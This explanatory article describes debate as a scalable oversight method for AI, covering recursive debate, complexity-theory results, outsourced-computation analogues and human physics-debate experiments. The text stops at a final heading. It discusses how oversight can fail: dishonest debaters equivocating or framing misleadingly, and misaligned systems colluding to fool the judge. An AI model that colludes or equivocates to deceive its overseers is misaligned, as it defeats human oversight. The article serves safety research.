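# Debate as an Oversight Method: How Much of an Argument Must Be Stated Before It Is Challenged

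## What does debate ask of a model's claim?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. One system makes a claim, a second system attacks it, and a judge weaker than both (a person or a smaller model) decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities have since developed other versions that differ a good deal in how much the first system must write down before the second attacks. Alice and Bob are common names for the two systems in papers, but plainer names are the proposer, which makes and defends the claim, and the challenger.

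### Work too large to check

Developers train language models partly by reward. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A program can score a sum, or code that comes with good tests, but much other work needs judgment, and scoring it quickly gets expensive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, gives the example of a model that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one contract, and their work would yield only one training example. They could not safely skim the contract, because a single character can matter. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas.

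In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science project. The agent could compute statistics for hundreds of subpopulations and write up only the most surprising result. No one had told it not to, and a reader of the finished paper might never find out.

The general problem is called scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. The Google DeepMind report sets a demanding standard, under which feedback should be as good as a person would give if they understood every reason the system had for its output and could reflect on it without limit. It is hard to see how anyone would confirm that a method had met that standard, but it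 shows why a quick look at the output is not enough.

Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise when others are done well without being able to do them, such as making a robot do a backflip. With still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so a second system has to point them out. The alleged flaw may itself be bogus, so the first system needs a chance to reply. That reply may be bogus too, and if the exchange continues far enough, it becomes a debate.

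### The basic game

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and picks a winner, following a simple instruction, for example that the winner is the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

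The two debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, and neither has the job of fooling the judge. The hope that debate will favor honesty rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater that plays to win does best by telling the truth and exposing what is false in the other's statements. They treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

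The disputed answer can be too long for the judge to read in full. If it is a hundred-page report, the debaters commit to their answers at the start and then reveal the small parts they want to argue about. When people don't have time to judge every debate, a model that has learned to predict their verdicts can judge most of them.

Much recent work uses a lopsided form of debate, in which only the proposer writes a solution and the challenger criticises it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sample the judge model eight times. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the challenger's is 1 − *r*, so if six votes go to the proposer, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the challenger agree with the solution if it finds nothing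 wrong.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent, but they set up consultancy in different ways. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the consultant defends an assigned answer and the judge can ask probing questions. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the judge asks no questions and the consultant defends its own answer. They argue that forcing a consultant to defend something it would not endorse can make the baseline artificially weak, which makes debate look better by comparison.

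### Debate in training and debate at answer time

Irving and colleagues intended debate for training. The systems play many debates with the judge's verdicts as rewards, and after training a system can simply state its answer without a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton that accompanies the paper of the same title by Kenton and colleagues, describes the same arrangement. At deployment, they keep only the proposer's first response and discard the rest, including the challenger. Their judge is also a language model. One attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and people could not judge such attempts fast enough for training.

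In the 2023 scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters still run after training when the system answers a question, but without human feedback. The user trusts the proposer's output unless the challenger points out a flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see a danger in relying on debate to check systems already under suspicion, because two somewhat misaligned systems could easily collude to fool the judge. They would train with debate first, starting from systems not yet misaligned enough to collude, and run full debates only once the systems are in use.

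A separate line of research uses "debate" in a different sense. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), several agents work on a question together over a number of rounds, each reading what the others wrote, and the output is a majority vote or the consensus they reach. The aim is a better answer to the question at hand. There is no weaker judge who has to choose between opposed sides, and the method does not address how to reward work that the judge cannot check.

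If debate is used only for training, the opening statement is both the proposer's first move and the only part of the debate that users will see. A proposer that learns to win with long, defensive openings will presumably give users long, defensive answers, whereas the later turns use only computation and judging time during training. Training may also fail to find good play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, complain that theorists have mostly analysed the game for a known judge and largely ignored how the debaters would learn to play it.

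### A code change that comes down to a version number

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a dispute can narrow with the example of a developer who wants to train a model to write large, complex pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). An expert would take too long to review each one in full during training, so a second model acts as the reviewer.

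The proposer submits its change. The challenger replies that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces through the function on that input, step by step, and argues that the value is right. The challenger disputes one step, a call to a library function (ready-made code from elsewhere), saying that the library does not behave as the proposer claims. The proposer cites the library's documentation. The challenger answers that the production environment, where the code will run, has a version of the library that differs from that documentation. The judge can now check the version number without having read or understood the rest of the pull request.

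The claim is the statement the proposer has to defend, in this case that the change does what it should. A subclaim is a smaller statement the proposer offers to support the claim, such as that the library call returns a given value. A leaf claim is a subclaim small enough for the judge to check directly, such as one stating the version number.

A mismatch in the version number shows only that the proposer relied on the wrong documentation. The library might behave the same way in both versions, and the function might be fine. The verdict makes sense because Irving and colleagues adopt a general rule that a debater can defeat its opponent by pointing out a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. The proposer's choice of what to state therefore matters a great deal, since a flaw in any statement can lose it the debate.

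At one extreme, the proposer submits the change and states only that "this code works". The challenger has the code but no stated reasoning to attack. It can allege that the code fails on some input, but the proposer can then make up whatever defence suits that allegation.

At the other extreme, the proposer explains in advance how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the 2023 protocol would require this in the example, and they call it "a significant sacrifice". Writing out support at the start, whether or not anyone will question it, is called front-loading. Suppose the change touches 300 functions and a full defence of each takes ten statements. The proposer then writes 3,000 statements, and a dispute like the one above uses only a handful, all from one function. Most of the writing is wasted, though the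 unused statements have some value as a commitment because the proposer cannot later change its explanation.

### Terms from the theory

Much of the work on this trade-off is mathematical and replaces the people and models with algorithms. Theorists model human judgment as an oracle, which gives a yes-or-no answer to any question in a single step without revealing how it reached the answer. When the judge consults the oracle in the 2023 model, a real person has to answer. The debaters can consult it too, which represents their ability to predict what people would say. This assumes that debaters predict people very accurately, a strong assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may overestimate the systems' abilities.

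Completeness means that an honest proposer with a correct claim can win, and soundness means that an honest challenger can defeat an incorrect claim. When the outcome depends partly on chance, completeness requires the honest proposer of a true claim to win with probability at least *c*, which is above one half, against every possible challenger. Soundness requires that no proposer of a false claim win with probability above *s*, which is below one half, against the honest challenger. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap between *c* and *s*. Soundness failures do more damage in training, as Elasky and colleagues observe, because accepting bad work teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting good work only withholds a reward.

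The theory sorts questions into complexity classes, which are sets of yes-or-no questions that a given kind of limited computation can answer. The usual limit is polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for feasible computation and usually limit the judge to it.

| Class | Definition | Counterpart in supervision |
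|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can answer these questions in polynomial time. | The judge can answer alone. |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. | The judge can check an answer once someone shows it. |
| MA | As NP, but the checker may use random numbers and may err with a small, bounded probability. | The judge checks an answer, but verdicts vary. |
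| PSPACE | An algorithm can answer these questions with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. | Debate between ideal players reaches this class. |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. | Debate reaches this class if the judge can also rely on cross-examination, the questioning of a copy of a debater that does not know what has happened since it spoke. |

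Irving and colleagues offer the correspondence as an analogy only, and do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Four costs

Every debate protocol spends four things, and a protocol that saves on one often spends more of another.

The first is the length of the opening statement. In the code example, the opening statement is the documentation the proposer writes before anyone objects.

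The debaters' computation is the effort it takes to find the right move, which is a winning defence for the proposer or the faulty line for the challenger. The 2018 analysis put no limit on it. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues required that the honest side need only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. This matters in practice because a system cannot win honestly if the honest strategy takes more computation than any real system has.

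The number of rounds is how many times the debaters exchange statements. The code dispute took several rounds. Kenton and colleagues train with one solution and one critique, and in a longer variant the proposer adds a rebuttal. Each added turn means generating another statement in every training debate.

The last thing to count is the judge's checks, which matter most when the judge is a person. There are two common ways to count them. The 2023 paper counts queries to the oracle, which are separate acts of human judgment that may each involve a lot of reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the question and the transcript that the judge has to inspect. This measure leaves out the length of the transcript, so a debate can have a low count and still be very long.

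One technique in that paper has the proposer write out every step of a computation. The challenger then names a single location, and the judge checks only that location. For the code change, this would mean a very long opening, one exchange and one small check. The dispute over the library version also ended in one small check, but after a short opening and several rounds. The judge does about as much work either way, so the choice between the two approaches depends on how much the proposer has to write and how hard it is for the challenger to find the right location.

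## How can checking one disputed path settle a large argument?

The dispute over the code change began with a whole pull request and ended with one version number because the debaters argued about a smaller part of the work at each turn. Recursive debate requires this narrowing. A disputed subclaim becomes the claim of the next round, until the judge can check what is left.

In Li and colleagues' version, the proposer splits its claim into *q* subclaims and says whether each is true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining these answers. The simplest rule is that the claim holds if every subclaim holds. The proposer loses at once if its answers don't combine to give its own claim. It also loses if the subclaims plainly would not settle the claim. Otherwise, the challenger picks one subclaim, and the proposer has to defend its answer by splitting that subclaim again. After *d*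 rounds they reach a leaf claim, which the judge checks. The proposer wins if its answer to the leaf claim is right.

If the claim is false and the combining rule is sound, at least one of the proposer's answers must be wrong, and the challenger picks it. The proposer must then defend that answer with further answers, at least one of which must also be wrong. The challenger keeps picking wrong answers until they reach a leaf, where the judge sees the error. An honest proposer with a true claim has given only correct answers, so every path the challenger might take ends at a leaf that the judge finds correct.

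The full tree of subclaims has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. With ten subclaims per split and six rounds, that is a million leaf claims, but the proposer writes only ten subclaims in each round, 60 in all, and the judge checks one leaf. Trees of about the same size can have very different shapes:

| Subclaims per split (*q*) | Rounds (*d*) | Leaf claims in the full tree | Subclaims the proposer writes |
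|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 60 |
| 100 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last row is complete front-loading. Moving up the table, the proposer writes less and the debate takes more rounds.

Irving and colleagues compare the single path to a game of Go. The best first move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game. This depends on both players being strong. If only one leaf in a million is false and the challenger picks subclaims at random, it will find that leaf once in a million debates. A proposer's win is therefore good evidence only if the challenger would have found a fault if there were one.

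Even a perfect challenger can only make the judge's verdict match the one that checking the whole tree would have given. In a forum comment, Irving describes debate as a way to speed up a large computation that one could in principle carry out by taking every branch. If people are systematically biased about the leaf claims, the full computation may give a bad answer, and debate will usually give the same one.

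### Halving a computation

Suppose a program runs for 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) steps, and the proposer makes a claim about its final state, meaning the full contents of its memory at the end. The challenger disputes that claim, but both accept the starting state. The proposer now states only the midpoint, which is the state after step 524,288. If the challenger rejects the midpoint, the dispute moves to the first half of the run, and if it accepts the midpoint, the dispute moves to the second half. Either way, the disputed stretch is now half as long, and the two sides still agree on its starting state and disagree on its final state. They then repeat the procedure on that stretch.

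Ten challenges leave 1,024 steps in dispute, and twenty leave one. The judge starts from the agreed state before that step, carries out the step and compares the result with the proposer's. The proposer has written out 20 intermediate states instead of more than a million.

The method needs intermediate states short enough for the judge to read, and much work has no midpoint that can be written down briefly. It also needs a challenger that knows which half is wrong. A dishonest proposer can take one false step and compute everything after it correctly, so only one of the 1,048,576 steps is false. The challenger then has to choose the half containing that step 20 times in a row, and guessing would work about once in a million debates. A challenger that has run the program itself can compare states, but in other subjects it may know that something is wrong without being able to say where.

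Irving and colleagues apply the same procedure to counting prime numbers. Suppose the proposer claims that there are 26 primes below 100 and 15 below 50. The second figure is right, but the first should be 25. The two claims imply 11 primes between 50 and 100, where there are only 10, so the challenger picks that range. The proposer splits the range again, and after a few more rounds it is left claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge can refute that by dividing by 7. Until then, the judge only has to add and subtract. For numbers of up to *n* binary digits, the debate takes about *n* rounds, while the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps to do the count.

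They would treat a long chain of reasoning similarly, by having a debater state the conclusion of the first half and then choosing which half to discuss. They add that halving a simulation works only if it is deterministic. If a step involves chance, two honest parties can get different results from the same state.

### Outsourced computation

Cryptographers studied this kind of contest long before anyone proposed it for training AI. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak judge with competing provers back to work by Feige and others in 1988. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum applied it to a client who pays several servers to run a program too demanding for the client's own computer. The client learns the correct result as long as at least one server is honest, without needing to know which one.

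The servers begin by stating their results, with no proof. If two results differ, the client searches for the point where the computations diverged. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe the search in *VerSum* (2014). The client asks both servers for the state after half the steps, then after three quarters if they agreed or one quarter if they didn't, and so on. The search ends with a state on which the servers agree, followed by a step on which they don't. Their own system works from a log of function calls. In their example, two servers have logs that read *abcde* and *abxyz*. The client compares the first two entries, which match, then the first four and the first three, which don't. It only has to work out what should come after *ab*.

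Both servers state their midpoints here, so the client can find the faulty stretch just by comparing two strings. The client doesn't need to read whole states, because each server sends a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Nobody can feasibly find two different sets of data with the same hash, so the hash commits the server to a state without revealing it. Once a single step is in dispute, the server reveals the parts of memory that the step uses, and the client checks them against the hash. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype, Quin, that does this for ordinary Windows programs.

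*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts the scheme to neural network training. If all the companies hired to train a model return the same output, nothing more happens. If two outputs differ, the referee finds the training step where they diverged, then the first operation in that step where they differ, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation remove the need for a second party, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

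Verde also gives figures for how much to record in advance. The companies save checkpoints (copies of the model's state) during training, and in a dispute they rerun only the disputed segment, saving more closely spaced checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they rerun less than 6% of the training. With 100, they rerun less than 1.1%, but storage for a model with eight billion parameters grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. Arun and colleagues also give up strict halving, because fingerprints are so short that sending up to 100 in one message is more efficient than exchanging them over several rounds. In the terms of the table above, they chose a wider tree with fewer levels.

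In Verde too, chance differences can cause a dispute between two honest companies. Computers round decimal numbers as they add them, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip add in the same order, but it slowed the training of a small language model by around 60%.

Optimistic rollups, blockchain systems that process transactions away from the main chain to save money, also post results that the chain assumes are valid until someone disputes them. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes the dispute window, in which anyone watching can submit evidence of a specific error. If the evidence holds up, the chain reverses the result and usually takes a deposit from whoever posted it. Users have to wait until the window closes before they can rely on a transaction, so leaving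 the proof until later delays them even when nobody objects. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a dispute over whether a transaction request belongs to a batch of 4,096. Repeatedly halving the disputed part takes 21 moves per player. If the chain has enough capacity to run the whole check at once, one move is enough, so it makes sense to stop splitting as soon as the judge can check what remains.

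This method depends on an exact program that every honest party can run. If every server is dishonest, the client may accept a wrong result. If they all return the same wrong result, there is no dispute to settle.

### Why ideal debaters reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues showed that debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, if the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computation and the judge runs in polynomial time.

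They build up to this one turn at a time, and one of their examples is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Bob needs only to name a better one, and Alice can win only by naming the best. Write *H*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the judge sides with Alice after hearing her move *x* and Bob's move *y*. Alice can win exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*x*, *y*) = 1,

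which reads "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, the judge sides with Alice".

The judge may be missing something, though. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. The debate stops when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure is not enough, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport. Alice also cannot switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

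With a polynomial number of turns, the formula becomes

∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> ∀*x*<sub>3</sub> … *H*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>, …) = 1.

By a standard theorem, every question in PSPACE can take this form, and the halving game illustrates the idea of the proof. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory has at most 2<sup>1000</sup> different states, so if it ever stops, it stops within 2<sup>1000</sup> steps. To show that it gets from state *A* to state *B* in that time, the proposer names a midpoint state *M* ("there is an *M*"), and the challenger chooses either half ("for every choice of half"). After 1,000 such rounds, only a single step remains, which the judge can check. Each state is only 1,000 bits long, although the whole computation is far too long to write down.

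Debate of this kind can decide only problems in PSPACE, because an algorithm can work out who wins by trying one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory for each.

The theorem doesn't account for how hard it is to find the moves. In the example, an honest proposer has to know the machine's state after 2<sup>999</sup> steps, and the challenger has to know whether the state the proposer gives is right. Li and colleagues point out that spotting the flawed subclaim may take far more computation than producing the subclaims did. This is a serious obstacle for real debaters, though not for debaters with unlimited computation.

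Real debates also have a fixed length, and some questions need more turns than the limit allows. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that says so and can defend it. They imagine a debate, limited to 100 moves, about who will win a game. Alice says the game will go on too long to settle. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice was wrong. Without this defence, a debater could win every time by pleading ignorance, and debate would be useless.

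### The 2018 pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, using images of handwritten digits. Language models were too weak at the time to debate in words, so the researchers gave the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for greater ability. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal.

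The judge was first trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, one player had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time and could not lie about what it contained. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, and they tried thousands of continuations before each move.

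| | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar commits to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 pixels | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate columns give the share of images on which the honest player won. In the middle column, the judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. In the last column, the liar had to name its digit before the first pixel, and the judge chose between the two named digits. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any succeeded. With four pixels, requiring the liar to commit raised the honest player's win rate by about 25 percentage points, more than twice the gain from debate without the commitment. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the liar's declaring its answer in advance, which they say reduces the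 number of arguments the honest player has to cover.

The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not show an empty spot where an 8 would have a line.

The experiment tested a gap in information in a game of four or six moves, and the players never broke a claim into subclaims. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version closer to recursive debate. Two players saw a photo of a cat or a dog and argued about it in words to a judge who couldn't see it. Each player could reveal a single pixel. The honest player might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If the liar calls it a blade of grass, the honest player can reply that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around that spot. The argument narrows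 until one pixel can settle it. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" in this game, but they played it only informally.

### How many bits the judge has to read

In the halving game, the judge follows 20 choices between halves and then checks one step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how little a judge needs to read in debates generally.

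A computation can be treated as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. The proposer writes out every gate's output, and the challenger names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If the circuit has *s* gates, naming one takes log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits. The judge reads those bits, the gate's two inputs and its output, a total of log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits. For 1,048,576 gates, that is 23 bits. This is close to the 20 choices in the halving game because picking out one place among a million takes about 20 bits, whether the challenger gives them all at once or one per round. Unlike in the halving game, though, the proposer must state more than a million values before the challenger responds.

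Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply this to the judge's own work. If a debate ends with the judge running a polynomial-time check, the proposer can write out every gate of that check instead, and the challenger can point to an error. The judge then reads only a small multiple of log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the question in bits. Their main theorem is that the questions debate can settle with this little reading are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger version of PSPACE that allows some fixed extra information for each question length.

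The judge cannot read many fewer bits than this. A judge that reads *k* bits, and chooses each one based on the bits it has already read, could look in at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> places. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge must be able to look at every one, so *k* must be at least 20. Letting the judge make random choices lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

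Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a million-bit question requires around 20 bits, however complex the problem. That is a little optimistic, because the number their method requires also depends on the size of the judge's check. If the check takes a trillion gates, 43 bits are needed. Both numbers are tiny, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computation, and the paper lists debaters with realistic limits as an open problem. The proof also assumes that everyone knows the circuit behind the judge's decision, but nobody can write out a person's judgment gate by gate.

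### Human judgment as a black box

That last assumption matters because of the theorem IP = PSPACE. Under this theorem, a judge who can ask random questions can check any answer in PSPACE with the help of one untrusted prover, so the second debater seems unnecessary.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These formulas agree with ordinary logic when *x* and *y* are 0 (false) or 1 (true), but they also have values at other numbers, such as *x* = 7. The judge catches a lying prover by testing the formulas at random numbers like these. The method fails if part of the check is a question to a person, because a person can say whether a contract clause is fair if a premise is true or false, but not if the premise has truth value 7.

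A proof relativises if it still works when everyone can consult the same oracle, a black box that here models a person. The proof that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because with an oracle that gives random answers, one prover is no longer enough to reach all of PSPACE. The argument for debate does, because it depends only on the judge's verdict *H* and not on how that verdict is reached, so consulting a person to compute *H* doesn't affect who wins.

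Two competing debaters therefore make up for not being able to look inside the judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that this relies on two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. They return to a single prover for computations that consult an oracle. According to Li and colleagues, this requires either that the computation still give the right result when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, or that the oracle follow a simple algebraic formula. Li and colleagues doubt that the algebraic methods behind IP = PSPACE could work for human judgment, because one would essentially have to "read the code" that produces it.

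## How precise must a claim be before it can be challenged?

In the halving game, the proposer's midpoint is a string of bits, so nobody can argue later about what it meant. When a claim is in English, the proposer can more easily reinterpret it after a challenge. For example, a proposer might say that a function "handles" bad input. The challenger shows that the function returns the wrong value for an empty list, and the proposer replies that it only meant the function doesn't crash. A team at OpenAI repeatedly saw moves like this in the second half of 2019, when it tested debate with people playing the AI systems.

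### Physics debates between people

In *Writeup*, their report on the project, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues start with the problem of paying an expert. Suppose a layperson hires a physicist to answer questions and pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist then has little reason to get them right. Rules that fixed this for people might also work for training an AI system that knows more than its supervisors, and if nobody could find such rules, that would be a bad sign for training AI.

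In each debate, two people who understood a question argued in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a worse answer by whatever means worked. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems need little mathematics but confuse most people. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team also tried reading-comprehension questions, with a judge who saw only quotes from the text, but preferred physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts. A question about slinkies (toy springs) caused trouble because videos showed what the slinky does, but the debaters couldn't find a good explanation of why, so they had little to base their arguments on.

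At first the debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to have workers on Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, judge the debates. The workers tended to rush. The team then switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

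The team's target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and thinking. Such a high target is quicker to test than a small statistical difference between two groups of judges. It also suits the theory, which predicts that honesty has a systematic advantage that should be obvious if it exists.

The dishonest debaters often got away with ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them or complaining that they were badly specified, and judges lost track of which objections still needed a reply. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest side asked what "density varying" meant and added a question of its own. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points.

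Dishonest debaters also did well when they framed the problem. They broke it down in a misleading way, then filled in the pieces with statements that were individually true. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking this framework seemed to do worse than those who had a constructive case of their own.

### Structured rounds

By the end of 2019, the team's rules required debaters to state their claims separately and argue about one at a time. At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Both write at the same time, so neither can react to the other or frame the debate first. Each supports their position with two to four claims, and the whole argument, including the statement it supports, must fit in 250 characters, or around 40 words.

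Each debater then writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. An objection can target a single claim or the way the claims fit together. The debater who receives an objection either concedes it, which adds it to their argument, or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose this objection.

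The debate ends at a fixed depth, or earlier if no challenged objections remain. The judge focuses on the final round, using earlier rounds only for context, and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater proven to have lied loses, and anything both sides accept counts as true. They were less sure what a judge should conclude when nobody objects.

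Under these rules, a debater can no longer ignore an objection. But 40-word arguments leave a lot undefined, and dishonest debaters soon exploited this.

### A claim with two meanings

In the OpenAI report's example debate, the dishonest debater says there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. The dispute narrows to the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater counts 5 primes instead of 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach that count, the debater can claim 3 primes up to 5 and 2 more "between 5 and 10".

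If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the second claim is true because 5 and 7 are both prime, but 5 has been counted twice, so the total of 5 doesn't follow. If it excludes 5, the total follows, but the second claim is false because 7 is the only prime. A debater who never says which meaning applies can include 5 when the opponent challenges the count and exclude it when the opponent challenges the addition.

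In general, the proposer argues that *X* is true, that *X* implies *Y*, and that *Y* is therefore true. *X* is true on one reading and implies *Y* on another, but no single reading is true and also implies *Y*. The proposer uses whichever reading supports the step being challenged. This is closely related to what philosophers call the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

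The issue of precision came up in the physics debates. In one, the question was what happens when air escapes from a large bubble inside an iceberg floating in a tub of water. One debater argued that the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, so water would spill out of the tub.

Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms and the bubble, which lies entirely below the waterline, takes up 300 litres. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water. A litre of water weighs a kilogram and the air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg has 900 litres below the waterline, of which 600 are ice and 300 are air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg settles until 900 litres of ice are below the waterline.

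| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | Is it true that displacement increases? | If it did, would the water rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air inside it | 900 litres | 900 litres | No | Yes |
| The ice only | 600 litres | 900 litres | Yes | Not necessarily |

The water level does not change. The proposer means the ice if the challenger disputes that displacement increases, but means the ice and the air together if the challenger disputes that water spills over.

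The phrase has further meanings. "Displacement" might refer to the volume of ice under the water or to the volume that its weight pushes aside. "Weight" might be mass times gravity, or that force minus the slight buoyancy from the surrounding air. A very literal reader could also count displaced air. Barnes and colleagues consider volume and displacement fairly easy concepts for a judge and expect much more trouble with harder ones.

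### Why the judge cannot just demand precision

A judge who ruled against every vague statement would also rule against honest debaters. Nobody can define "displacement" precisely enough for such a judge in 40 words and still have room for an argument. Recursion makes the problem worse because each round takes a small piece out of a larger argument and drops the context that helped to fix its meaning.

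When a phrase has only two readings, the challenger can ask which one the proposer meant. This fails when settling the meaning takes more text than the judge can read. A phrase with ten independent two-way ambiguities has 1,024 readings. Resolving nine of the ambiguities still leaves two readings, which is enough for the proposer to equivocate. The definitions may also contain terms that need defining.

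The challenger can instead try to explain the switch by telling the judge that the proposer earlier needed the total displacement to rise and now defends only a rise for the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. The judge has to keep both readings of a single phrase in mind and remember where the proposer used each one.

Barnes and colleagues also describe the problem in terms of the halving game. If the program's memory holds more bits than the whole debate transcript, the proposer can describe a midpoint only loosely. This does little harm in the first round, because the endpoints are definite. They assume that one midpoint follows from the agreed start and a different one leads to the false final state. The two midpoints differ in at least one bit, so the challenger asks for that bit and attacks whichever half the answer makes false.

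After another split, the proposer may have described the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch only loosely. Exponentially many midpoints may fit some reading of the start, and exponentially many others may fit some reading of the end, with no midpoint fitting both. The challenger would then need far too many questions to find which half contains the error.

The schemes for outsourced computation solve a similar problem by using hashes to commit a server to a state without anyone reading it. But nobody can hash what a debater meant by "the iceberg". The theory also allows debaters unlimited computation, so they could find two states with the same hash.

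### Questioning a copy that has not heard the rest

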